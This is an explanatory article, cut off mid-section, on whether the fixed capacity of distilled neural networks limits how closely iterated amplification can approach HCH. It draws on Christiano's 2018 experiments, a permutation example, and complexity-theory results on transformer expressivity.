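# Whether the fixed size of distilled models limits what iterated amplification can reach

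## What are iterated amplification, distillation and HCH?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions that no person can answer or check alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a way to build systems that outperform people and still follow human judgment. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. If the cycle ran forever and the learning were perfect, the model would end up answering like HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary tree in which a person can consult perfect copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Real models are neural networks of a fixed size, which may limit how closely they can match this unbounded tree.

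### Amplification and distillation

A model learns from a training signal, which is anything that indicates how good its answers are. In Go, a program can count the score, and for pictures, a person can supply the right label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can do such a task alone or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt, and waiting to see how a transit system performs would delay each data point by ten years.

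Their solution is to give the person, H, help from the current model, X. Amplification combines the two into a larger system, Amplify(X), in which H chooses subquestions, gives each to a copy of X, reads the replies and decides on an answer. Distillation then trains a single fast model, the student, to directly produce the answers that this slow system, the teacher, gives. Ajeya Cotra's explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, summarizes the method as a one-line loop that replaces the current model with Distill(Amplify(H, model)).

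Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's public transit is better. H first asks one copy of X which design would be more useful to riders, another which would cost less, and another what could go wrong with each. The copies can run one after another, so a later subquestion can build on an earlier reply. H then weighs the replies, which takes value judgments as well as facts, such as how much extra cost a better service for poor districts is worth. The amplification is complete when H writes down a verdict.

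For the distillation, the system stores the original question with its verdict, along with many other such pairs. The student trains on these pairs to produce the verdict when it is given the question and the designs, but not the subquestions.

In the next round, H puts subquestions to the new student. If the last round's training questions included "which design would cost less in total?", H has already answered it by splitting it into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the student has learned to give the result directly. H's answer to the transit question now uses two levels of splitting, although H has done only one in this round. For this to work, the training questions must also cover the subquestions, and in a realistic setting Christiano and colleagues leave it to the designer to ensure that they do.

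The process has to start from something a person can do unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. People demonstrate such small tasks, the model learns them, and people can then do slightly larger tasks with its help. Splitting tasks into parts doesn't have to be efficient for the model to improve. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is enough if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, because the model then has something better than itself to learn from.

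*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as its main analogy because the program learned in much the same way. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that quickly suggests moves. In the amplification step, a search procedure calls the network many times to look further ahead and find better moves. In the distillation step, the network trains to predict the search's choice without searching. After enough repetitions, the network reaches a fixed point, where searching no longer changes its predictions. The big difference is that Go has an external measure of success, while in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines replies.

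### The training loop of 2018

The 2018 implementation has no separate rounds. Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side:

1. The system draws a question, H answers it with the help of the current X, and the system records every decision H makes: each subquestion and the final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict what H would do next.
3. The system draws many more questions and answers them with H′ in the place of H, keeping each question and its final answer.
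4. X trains on those question-and-answer pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

The system uses the predictor H′ to save the person's time. H′ only has to learn how H splits questions and combines replies, which is much simpler than learning to solve the problems, so it needs far fewer examples. In the experiments, H was a short hand-written program rather than a person, and the system called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. H′ has to keep training, however, because the replies it handles keep changing as X improves.

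One of the toy tasks shows how ability spreads upwards. The model receives a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another, and has to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. For k = 13 and item 5, H asks X where item 5 goes after six applications, then asks X where *that* item goes after six more, and looks up the last step directly. At the start X answers at random and is no use to anyone. But H can do two or three applications by look-up alone, so X learns those first. With that help H can manage four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Each level of difficulty becomes learnable once the level below it is reliable, and X chases a target that moves as it learns. (It learned all five toy tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers.)

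Only the student, X, remains after training, since the splitting served to make training data. Christiano and colleagues stress that even during training the system performs only one step of splitting per question, and that the procedure inside the finished student will generally not look like the tree of subquestions behind its training. They consider this an advantage, because cutting an interesting problem into pieces and solving each in isolation can be very inefficient, and a student that is free to treat the problem as a whole may find a shorter way. The finished student also has to do whatever work the tree would have done within a single network.

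### HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes the ideal behind the method with a thought experiment he first published in January 2016. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano presents HCH as the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems.

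Amplification leaves HCH unchanged, because a person who can consult HCH is, by definition, HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls HCH the fixed point of the amplification operator and the limit of training a model to imitate its own amplified version. According to a footnote, reaching that limit requires infinite training data, infinite training time and an infinitely large model.

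Readers of paulfchristiano's post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes a question on to the machine unchanged, so does every copy, and no one answers it. A commenter named Vaniver gave the usual answer, which is that Hugh should answer what he can himself and pass on only smaller pieces of the rest, as a mathematician might hand out three lemmas and wait for the proofs. If the pieces always get smaller, every branch ends. Otherwise, the definition does not pick out a single system. For example, it might also fit a machine that gives some strange answer which persuades every Hugh who reads it to repeat it. Christiano conceded in reply that ruling out such bad solutions would take work.

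Cutting the tree off at a chosen depth removes the ambiguity. Let HCH(0) be the person answering alone, and let HCH(d) be the person with access to HCH(d − 1). The people at the bottom answer without consulting any machine, and their answers determine those one level up, and so on to the top. If a question can be fully broken down within d levels, HCH(d) and the unlimited HCH give the same answer. In practice, it also matters who the person is and how long each copy may think.

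### Why nobody can run the tree

Another commenter on the post, cousin_it, proposed a version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and may ask ten questions. Counting from below the person at the top, the first level has ten people, the second has a hundred, and the tenth has ten billion, which is more than the population of the Earth. Answering one question takes about 11 billion working days, or some 30 million years of labour, and one more level would multiply that by ten. In general, a tree with b questions per person has b^d people at depth d.

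paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people can pass along references to long documents, but said most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was one of them, arguing that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

Distillation is meant to avoid this work. Suppose it is perfect. A student X₀ that has learned to imitate the person alone then answers exactly like HCH(0). The person with ten copies of X₀ is as good as HCH(1), and a student X₁ that learns from this pairing answers like HCH(1) in a single step. The person with ten copies of X₁ is as good as HCH(2). After ten such rounds, the student matches the tree with ten billion people at the bottom, yet no training answer took more than one person and ten calls to a model. If each round used 100,000 training questions, ten rounds would take ten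 million calls. Each further round would add a million calls, while each further level of the tree would multiply the number of people at the bottom by ten.

All of this leans on the word "perfect". Each student has to reproduce its teacher, and each teacher is stronger than the one before.

### The version that someone could build

No real model imitates anybody perfectly, so paulfchristiano defines a second object to allow for this. For a particular prediction algorithm P, such as a neural network of a certain size and the procedure that trains it, HCHᴾ is "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ". The person consults P's own predictions instead of perfect copies. He warns that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH.

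The transit question illustrates the difference. Suppose P habitually underestimates maintenance costs. In HCHᴾ, the person reads those low estimates and recommends the design that is expensive to maintain. P's task is to predict what this person says after reading them, so the bad recommendation is the correct prediction. If P's task were to predict HCH instead, the same recommendation would be a mistake (assuming people in the ideal tree would get the costs right), and P could use any information it had about the tree's likely answer.

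That is one reason to expect, as paulfchristiano does, that HCHᴾ will generally predict worse than a direct prediction of HCH. In the same post, paulfchristiano writes that HCHᴾ is easier to implement. This is because anyone can put a person in front of the current model and record the person's answer, while no one can record an answer from HCH. Iterated amplification is a way of training towards HCHᴾ, with the student in the role of P. As paulfchristiano notes, the definition also implies that HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P.

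### What a network can represent

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the result to the next layer. The network's size is its number of weights, and its depth is its number of layers, or roughly how many steps of computation it can perform in sequence. Training adjusts the weights but does not add weights or layers. For example, the student that Christiano and colleagues trained used six layers to process its input and three more to produce its answer, each 512 numbers wide, throughout training.

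A task is representable by a network if some setting of the weights makes the network do it. For example, a formula with two weights, b + wx, always gives a straight line, so it cannot represent a curve, and more data or longer training will not help. Adding a third weight, for x², makes some curves representable. Training may still fail to find the right weights for a representable task, so it is hard to tell from a failure whether the network could have represented the task.

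Capacity here means the full range of what a network of a given size and depth can represent. It covers both stored information and computation. To compare construction costs from memory, a student must hold facts about past projects in its weights. In the permutation task, the student has no such facts to memorise, because the permutation comes with the question, but it must get from the input to the answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything down in between. A model that first writes out intermediate text and reads it back, called a chain of thought, can carry out more steps. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) counts a longer chain of thought, along with more weights, among the ways to give a student more expressive power.

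A student that applied σ once per layer would run out of layers long before it completed 63 applications. It could still succeed with a method that needs fewer layers, such as doubling the number of applications at every layer, if some setting of its weights implements that method and training finds it.

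## How does the argument for a cap run?

If no setting of the student's weights gives the answers HCH would give, more training cannot produce them. The argument for a cap starts from this observation. Let F be the set of all functions from questions to answers that the network can represent. The size of the network stays fixed, and so does the way it runs, whether in a single pass or with a chain of thought up to some maximum length. The argument has three premises:

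1. Every student that distillation produces is a member of F.
2. If the students approach a limit over many rounds, that limit is also a member of F.
3. HCH is not a member of F.

It follows that iterated amplification with this network cannot settle at HCH. (The argument assumes questions that break down completely, so that HCH has one definite answer to each.)

### Which premises need evidence?

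Premise 1 is true by definition, because each round produces some setting of the same network's weights and F covers every such setting. It would fail only if developers switched to a larger network between rounds.

In January 2016, paulfchristiano used the same kind of reasoning to argue that HCHᴾ can be no more capable than the predictor P. He put a matching limit on two related systems, one in which a learner tries to maximize a person's evaluation of its answers and one in which a market predicts what the person will say. So the limit doesn't depend on neural networks or on imitation. But he did not argue that P could not match HCH itself.

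Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only under an extra condition. In a comment on the same post, Rafael Harth described HCHᴾ as the limit of a series of predictors, each trained on the one before, and pointed out that reaching it would take infinitely many training steps. The limit of such a series can fall outside the set that contains all its members. For example, the output of a sigmoid unit, a common building block of networks, follows a smooth S-shaped curve. As the unit's weight grows, the curve gets steeper and approaches a sudden jump from 0 to 1, but no finite weight produces the jump itself.

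*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that whole networks of fixed size have the same gap, for several common building blocks and with distance measured as average error. It also proves that the weights must grow without bound as a network approaches a function that has no best approximation in the set. Weights can't grow forever on a real computer, because each one has a fixed number of bits. The network therefore has a finite number of settings, and F is finite too. A series of students from a finite set can approach a limit only if the students eventually stop changing, so the limit is one of the students. Premise 2 therefore holds for any network that someone could run. The students might instead cycle through the same few settings without ever settling, but none of those students would be HCH either.

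How far HCH is from F matters more than whether it lies outside F. For a given distribution of questions, let δ be the share on which the closest member of F disagrees with HCH. Every student in every round then disagrees with HCH on at least that share, whether or not the students approach a limit. The argument as stated applies equally whether δ is one in a billion, which nobody would notice, or a half, which would be a severe cap.

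Premise 3 needs the most evidence, because the definitions of HCH and F don't settle it. The closest early statement of the whole argument is in *a guide to iterated amplification and debate*, which uses chess as its example. An HCH tree can play perfectly by handing each possible next position to another copy until every line of play ends. According to the guide, a model trained by iterated amplification cannot do this. Each round trains the model to predict the answers of a system that thinks for much longer, so the model improves only where a faster algorithm gives the same answers. The guide predicts that such algorithms exist for a large class of tasks, but not for all.

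The guide gives no proof for chess, and the amount of work the tree does can't prove it, because a shorter method might give the same answer. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the same sum can be found by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result. Proving that a task is outside F requires ruling out every shortcut that would fit in the network, including those nobody has thought of. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* does this for searching a graph, with a proof that rests on a widely believed conjecture.

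HCH might also lie outside F simply because the network cannot imitate even one person. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this in a critique of Christiano's approach that he wrote in March 2018 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in May (MIRI 2018). To imitate people exactly, he argued, an AI's "learnable hypothesis space" would have to include "systems equivalent to entire human brains", and the scheme also requires it to imitate groups of people working together. A network too small to imitate one person exactly would already fall short of HCH(0), the person answering alone. Yudkowsky's own worry, however, was that a network large enough for the job would already be a dangerous superintelligence. Christiano replied that he did not think perfect imitation was plausible and that his approach did not rely on it.

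### An example with permutations

Suppose a network can represent the permutation task for at most 63 applications of the rule σ. Christiano and colleagues only asked their network about fewer than 64 applications, so their results don't show where its actual limit was.

H halves the number of applications as before, so a student that is reliable up to k applications gives a teacher that is reliable up to 2k + 1 (the extra one is a look-up). H alone can handle three. The table gives the largest number of applications each system can handle, assuming distillation is perfect wherever the network can represent the answer.

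| Student | HCH tree of the same depth | Teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X₁ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| X₂ | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| X₃ | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| X₄ | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| X₅ | 127 | 127 | 63 |
| X₆ | 255 | 127 | 63 |

With copies of X₄, H can answer questions about up to 127 applications. Distillation then produces X₅, which can again handle only 63. In every later round, the teacher reaches 127 and the student 63. HCH has no such limit. For 1,000 applications, nine halvings bring the number down to one, and the people at the bottom of the tree look up the answers.

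Readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, had already discussed how rounds of training relate to levels of the tree. In *All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*, Donovan described a "potentially incorrect" impression that the trained agent at step x is as capable as an HCH tree of depth x "if the underlying learning system is arbitrarily capable". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied, "That sounds right to me", but added that not every amplification procedure approximates a tree. For instance, if each agent may ask only one other agent one question, the result is a chain.

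The table is consistent with Donovan's claim through X₄, even though this network is far from arbitrarily capable. A limited learner can match the tree for several rounds and fail to match it only when the tree requires something outside F. Neither Donovan's comment nor Shah's reply covers that case.

The example also depends on how H splits the question. If σ rearranges 64 items, every item returns to its starting place after at most 64 applications. If item 5 returns after seven, for example, then 1,000 applications take it to the same place as six, because 1,000 is 142 sevens with six left over. H could therefore ask copies of X₄ where the item is after two applications, after three, and so on up to 63. Those replies and one look-up would give the answer for any number of applications. A single amplification would then extend the range from powers up to 63 to every power, but H would have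 to ask about sixty questions instead of two.

A student could use the same shortcut if its network had room for it. The hypothetical network has no room by assumption. For a real network, that would need evidence beyond showing that it has too few layers to copy H's halving step by step.

### When the gains stop

More generally, let s be the student's skill at the start of a round, measured by a single score. Amplification raises the score to s + a, and distillation then loses d, so the next student starts at s + a − d. Progress continues while a is greater than d and stops when they are equal. In the permutation example, a and d are both 64 from X₅ on.

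If a and d stayed the same in every round, with a larger than d, the score would rise without limit. A cap therefore requires the loss to grow or the gain to shrink as the student improves. Suppose a student starts at 50 points and amplification always adds 10. If distillation loses 4 points in the first round, 7 in the second, 9 in the third and 10 from then on, the student rises to 56, 59 and then 60. After that, the student stays at 60 and the teacher at 70.

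Yudkowsky described such a loss in his critique. In AlphaGo, he wrote, training can capture "some but not all" of the details that the search reveals. Searching again with the trained network then imitates a longer and wider search. He judged this stronger than the previous search but weaker than one that really ran that long and wide. The loss d is therefore above zero but smaller than the gain a. Yudkowsky did not say that the network's size caused the loss, or that the loss would catch up with the gain.

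Amplification can also stop producing gains. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, published by MIRI, a Go-playing network feeds its own state back into itself and plays somewhat better the longer it runs. If it stops improving after a certain number of steps, training a second network to jump straight to the later steps won't produce a player of unlimited strength. Making the second network larger wouldn't help, because there is no further improvement for it to learn. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

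So a halt in progress isn't in itself evidence of a cap on what the network can represent, and neither is a gap between teacher and student. In the 2018 experiments, the student was always less accurate than its teacher, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to its learning by imitating the teacher. Some of this gap may be delay, since the teacher improves while the student is still catching up. One could test this by freezing the teacher and continuing to train the student. If the gap closes, it was delay, but if it stays, the cause could be limited capacity, too little data or a training procedure that misses the right weights.

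A distilled model can even outperform the amplified system. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports that a model trained to work without its optimized harness (the outer program that calls a model many times) scored higher than the base model did with the harness.

Finally, a single score doesn't show which tasks the student is good at. Christiano and colleagues point out that the choice of training questions determines how the model allocates its capacity. A student that has stopped improving overall might therefore still get better at cost estimates if it trained on more of them, though it would probably get worse at something else.

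### Three claims about the cap

People who say that iterated amplification has a cap may mean that the final student is no better than the best member of F, that training stalls below this best member, or that the system people use is weaker than HCH. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Premise 1 alone implies that the final student is no better than the best member of F, by any standard of "best". The same is true of ordinary supervised learning, since it chooses from the same settings of the weights. This bound doesn't limit how good the best member is. In the permutation example the best member stops at 63 applications, but a network with room for the shortcut would have no such limit.

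The low maintenance estimates in the transit example could make training stall below the best member of F. Even if some member gives HCH's verdict on every design, H will keep recommending the wrong design as long as no member can estimate the costs correctly, and nothing in the training data will indicate the better verdicts. paulfchristiano suspects that HCHᴾ may fail to match the full capability of P, and this is one reason it might.

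Reinforcement learning has a well-studied version of this problem. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaZero, and call expert iteration closely analogous to an update in Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. At each update, it adds the immediate reward to its current estimate of later reward and trains its network on the sum. It learns from targets that depend on its own earlier estimates, much as a student in iterated amplification learns from answers built on its predecessor's replies.

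*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) sets out two conditions for such methods to succeed. Realizability means that the network can represent the correct final estimates. Bellman completeness means that updating any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. With realizability alone, finding a nearly optimal strategy can take exponentially many samples. For amplification, the condition matching completeness would be that Amplify(X) is in F whenever X is. The permutation network fails this condition at 63, because its teacher reaches 127.

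*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) proves a bound for a related problem, estimating the value of a fixed strategy. The same reasoning would bound how far training could stall below the best member in amplification, under the strong assumption that a full round of amplification and distillation always shrinks the difference between two starting systems to at most a fraction γ of what it was, with γ below 1.

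Let X* be a student that another round leaves unchanged, and let e be its distance from HCH. Amplification leaves HCH unchanged, so starting a round from HCH and distilling it perfectly would give the best member of F, at distance δ from HCH. By the assumption, X* is at most γe from this best member. The distance from X* to HCH can't be greater than the two steps combined, so

e ≤ γe + δ, and therefore e ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

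If the best member of F disagrees with HCH on 2% of questions and γ is 0.5, the stalled student disagrees on at most 4%. If γ is 0.9, the bound is 20%. The student may do much better than these bounds. If δ is zero, so that HCH lies in F, a stalled student must be HCH.

But there is no general reason to expect γ to be below 1 for amplification. If H needs three correct replies and each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, H's answer will be wrong almost 6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that their teacher was slightly less accurate on questions at one level of difficulty than the student was on the level below, because the teacher needed several correct replies at once. A person who notices when replies contradict each other could instead reduce the errors. So the size of the network doesn't settle whether training stalls below the best member, because that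 depends partly on how H splits and checks the work.

Whether the system in use is weaker than HCH depends on whether people use the student alone. If they do, premises 1 and 3 imply that it won't give all of HCH's answers. But H working with copies of X₄ can handle 127 applications, twice what any student in the example can represent, and another level of splitting would bring that to 255. This combined system is not a member of F, even though each copy is. The student's cap therefore extends to the system in use only with the added premise that people discard the splitting after training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018.

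## What can a person-and-copies tree compute that a fixed network cannot?

Premise 3 of the argument for a cap is that HCH lies outside F, the set of functions the student's network can represent. This could be true because the network can't store all the knowledge HCH uses, or because it can't do enough computation to produce HCH's answers.

### How many functions fit in a network?

A network with N weights of p bits each has 2^(pN) possible settings, so F contains at most 2^(pN) functions. The number of possible yes/no functions grows much faster. An n-bit input has 2^n possible values, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions.

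A network with ten billion 16-bit weights has a pN of 160 billion. If each question is 40 bits long, or about five typed characters, there are 1.1 trillion possible questions and 2^(1.1 trillion) ways to answer them all yes or no. The network can represent fewer than one in 2^(900 billion) of these. Allowing approximation doesn't help much. For most functions, even the best setting of the weights is right on less than 73% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

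Most functions have no description shorter than the full table of their answers, but HCH can be described by specifying only the person and the rule that the person can consult copies. Because everyone in the tree is the same person, a network that can imitate this person working alone already stores all the knowledge in the tree, and extra levels add only computation. In the 2018 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a short program took the person's place, so the network had to store almost nothing.

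Facts that people gather from outside are an exception. Suppose each of the ten billion people at the bottom of the ten-level tree looks up one page in a library. At 16,000 bits a page, they read 160 trillion bits in total, a thousand times what the network's weights can hold. A student without access to the library would have to store whichever of those facts matter for any of the questions it might face.

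A short description also doesn't guarantee that a function is in F. A short program can go through all the yes/no functions of 40 bits in a fixed order, stop at the first one that no setting of the ten billion weights computes, and use that function to answer. The counting bound guarantees that such a function exists, so the network can't run this program even though it has room to store it.

### The person as a fast program

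Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the question. Applying it to HCH requires a precisely defined stand-in for the person. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses an arbitrary polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The problems such a program can decide on its own form the class P. The paper is mainly about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but it also compares debate with amplification.

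If this program can consult copies of itself in a tree of polynomial depth, the tree can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give examples including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps when its state fits in polynomial memory.

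A quantified formula shows where this power comes from. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1. Is there an x such that, for every y, some z makes the statement "x or y is 1, and y differs from z" true?

H can answer by fixing one variable at a time. When the question begins "is there an x", H asks one copy about the rest of the question with x = 0 and another copy about it with x = 1, and answers yes if either reply is yes. When it begins "for every y", H does the same with y but answers yes only if both replies are yes. The copies at the bottom of the tree have a value for every variable and check the statement.

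| x | y | Statement with z = 0 | Statement with z = 1 | Does some z work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | no |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | yes |
| 1 | 0 | false | true | yes |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | yes |

When x is 0, no z works for y = 0, so that branch returns no. When x is 1, some z works for each value of y, so that branch returns yes and H answers yes.

With 100 variables, the tree has 100 levels and about 10^30 people at the bottom. A single worker could still evaluate it with very little memory, finishing one branch before starting the next and keeping only the partial results along the current path. So a tree of polynomial depth can't go beyond PSPACE, provided that the messages stay polynomially short. A fast program can rewrite any PSPACE problem as a quantified formula, so the tree can also decide every problem in PSPACE.

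### Trees of unlimited depth

HCH itself has no limit on depth. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, describes a chain in which each person carries out one step of a computation and passes the entire contents of memory to a copy, who carries out the next step. The chain can be exponentially long, but the memory has to fit in a message, so this strategy can only solve problems in PSPACE.

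Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gets around this by using questions about small pieces of the memory. A person might ask what state the computer is in after step i, or which symbol is then j places away from the one it is reading. The answer depends on a few similar questions about step i − 1. A computation with 2^100 steps requires a tree with about 2^100 levels, but any step number has at most 31 digits, so every question is short. Trees of this kind can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

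If all the questions have polynomial length, EXP is also the upper limit on what such a tree can compute, because there are only exponentially many such questions and a computer could work through them all in exponential time.

The limit disappears in a version of HCH where messages may contain pointers to texts of any length. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that this version can decide every problem a computer program can decide given unlimited time. Premise 3 then needs no conjecture. The program that finds a function the network can't compute eventually finishes, so people in the tree could carry it out and give answers that lie outside F. The same construction works against networks whose size grows polynomially with the length of the question. The task is very artificial, though, so this result doesn't show whether the tree has an advantage on questions people would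 want to ask.

These theorems also place no limit on the model's power. Irving and colleagues allow arbitrary computation and limit only the supervision, and Hubinger assumes that training finds the best possible model. The results therefore show which answers training would reward, rather than which answers a real student could learn to give. Irving and colleagues call their arguments analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat the same gap as a flaw in the original debate proposal, where the honest side may have to simulate exponentially many steps. They design protocols in which it needs to simulate only polynomially many.

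### What if small networks could match the tree?

To compare networks with PSPACE, we can let the network's size grow polynomially with the length of the question, which is more generous than the student's fixed size, and let it write a chain of thought of polynomial length. A circuit of polynomial size can simulate the entire run, so the network's answers fall in the class P/poly. This class allows a different circuit for every question length and places no restriction on how the circuits are found, so it covers weights produced by any kind of training.

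If such networks could represent every tree of polynomial depth, all of PSPACE would be inside P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that a formula with only one switch between "there is" and "for every" could then replace any quantified formula. This would be surprising, because a quantified formula with 100 variables can switch up to 99 times.

The proof can be described in terms of amplification. Suppose Alice wants to convince a judge that a long quantified formula is true. She writes down the weights of a student that says the formula is true and that, she claims, answers all such questions correctly. Bob then looks for a question on which the student disagrees with its own amplified version. For example, the student might answer yes to "is there an x that makes this true?" but no for both x = 0 and x = 1. The judge can check any such disagreement with three calls to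 the student.

If Bob can't find a contradiction, the student must be right about everything. The judge can directly check the cases with no variables left, and consistency then guarantees that the student is right with one variable, with two, and so on. So one claim and one challenge would settle any question in PSPACE, as long as a small enough student exists for Alice to write down. Irving and colleagues match each extra round of debate to a higher level of difficulty, but here rounds beyond the second would add nothing.

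Few complexity theorists expect this to be true, but nobody has ruled it out. Nobody has even proved that PSPACE is larger than P. Premise 3 is therefore very plausible but unproved for ordinary HCH and polynomial-size networks.

### What can a single pass compute?

Much tighter limits apply to a student that answers in a single pass. Most results are about transformers, the type of network used in current language models and in Christiano and colleagues' student. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions.

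AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can decide with a fixed depth and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may read any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count. In both classes, circuits for longer questions may be wider but not deeper.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines why a single pass stays within TC⁰. One can replace each operation inside a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, then connect the circuits of all the layers. Some of these circuits need threshold gates because they average many numbers. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input, so the depth of the combined circuit doesn't either. The result assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n.

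Making the network wider doesn't remove this limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with input length. If the number of bits used for each value stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer can't go beyond AC⁰. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, doesn't raise the TC⁰ limit either.

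Researchers proved in the 1980s, without relying on conjectures, that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s. An HCH tree can, because H can cut the string in half, ask a copy about each half and compare the replies. Premise 3 therefore holds for transformers with fixed depth and precision, once the strings are long enough. This argument fails if the precision can grow with the input, because threshold gates can count the 1s.

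The same limit applies when someone calls a student several times. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a circuit of fixed depth, provided that the steps between runs are also circuits of fixed depth. So if H's part is simple enough, one round of amplification with ten questions produces a teacher that is still in TC⁰, as does any fixed number of rounds. When the people in the tree are this limited, the tree can leave TC⁰ only if its depth grows with the question.

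### Searching a graph

Gai, Block and Risteski, in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, use a problem called reachability to show a gap between what a model can do in a single call and what a harness can do with many. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with one-way links between them, contains a path from a vertex s to a vertex t.

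Checking whether two vertices are linked is a look-up, well within AC⁰. A harness can use these checks to search the graph outwards from s, marking every vertex it reaches. For 1,000 vertices, the search needs at most a million checks and about 3,000 bits of memory. To find out whether s can reach t, a person could instead ask copies, for every vertex m, whether s can reach m and m can reach t, each within 500 steps. After ten levels of halving, each question is about a single link.

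The student has to answer from the whole graph at once. Gai and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can do this for all graphs in a single pass, assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain the class NL. A problem is in NL if a machine that can guess, and needs only one successful series of guesses, can decide it with a logarithmic amount of memory. Reachability is in NL because the machine can start at s and keep guessing the next vertex. With a million vertices, it needs only 20 bits to store its current vertex.

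The proof works by showing that reachability is as hard as anything else in NL:

1. Take any problem in NL and a machine that solves it. With so little memory, the machine has only polynomially many possible states.
2. Make each state a vertex, and add a link wherever the machine can go from one state to another. The machine can reach a yes exactly when a path leads from its starting state to its accepting state.
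3. An AC⁰ circuit can construct this graph, because each possible link depends on at most one bit of the input.
4. If a TC⁰ circuit could decide reachability, joining it to the circuit from step 3 would give a TC⁰ circuit for the original problem.

Therefore, if a student could decide reachability in a single pass, all of NL would be inside TC⁰. Step 3 matters because a more powerful way of constructing the graph could do the hard part of the work itself. According to Gai and colleagues, the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain NL is widely believed.

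Gai and colleagues also prove a lemma that a chain of thought doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The number of possible chains is then polynomial, so a circuit can include all of them. It tests in parallel whether every token (a word or part of a word) in each chain is what the model would have written at that point and whether the final answer is yes. It accepts if any chain passes. This adds only two layers of gates, so the student remains in TC⁰. The argument fails for longer chains because there are too many to include, and Gai and colleagues don't identify the exact length at which a chain of thought starts to help.

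Asking many copies the same question and taking a vote doesn't help either. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study graphs with two-way links, where the model has to say which of two vertices is connected to a given vertex s. They prove that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is hardly better than chance. The proof assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain L, a class like NL but without guessing. The tree of halved distances avoids this problem because people at each level build on answers from the level below.

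### The permanent

A calculation with a huge tree may have a shortcut, as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 does. Two similar formulas from algebra, the permanent and the determinant, differ in this respect. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and the sum covers every possible choice. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. In larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in their signs.

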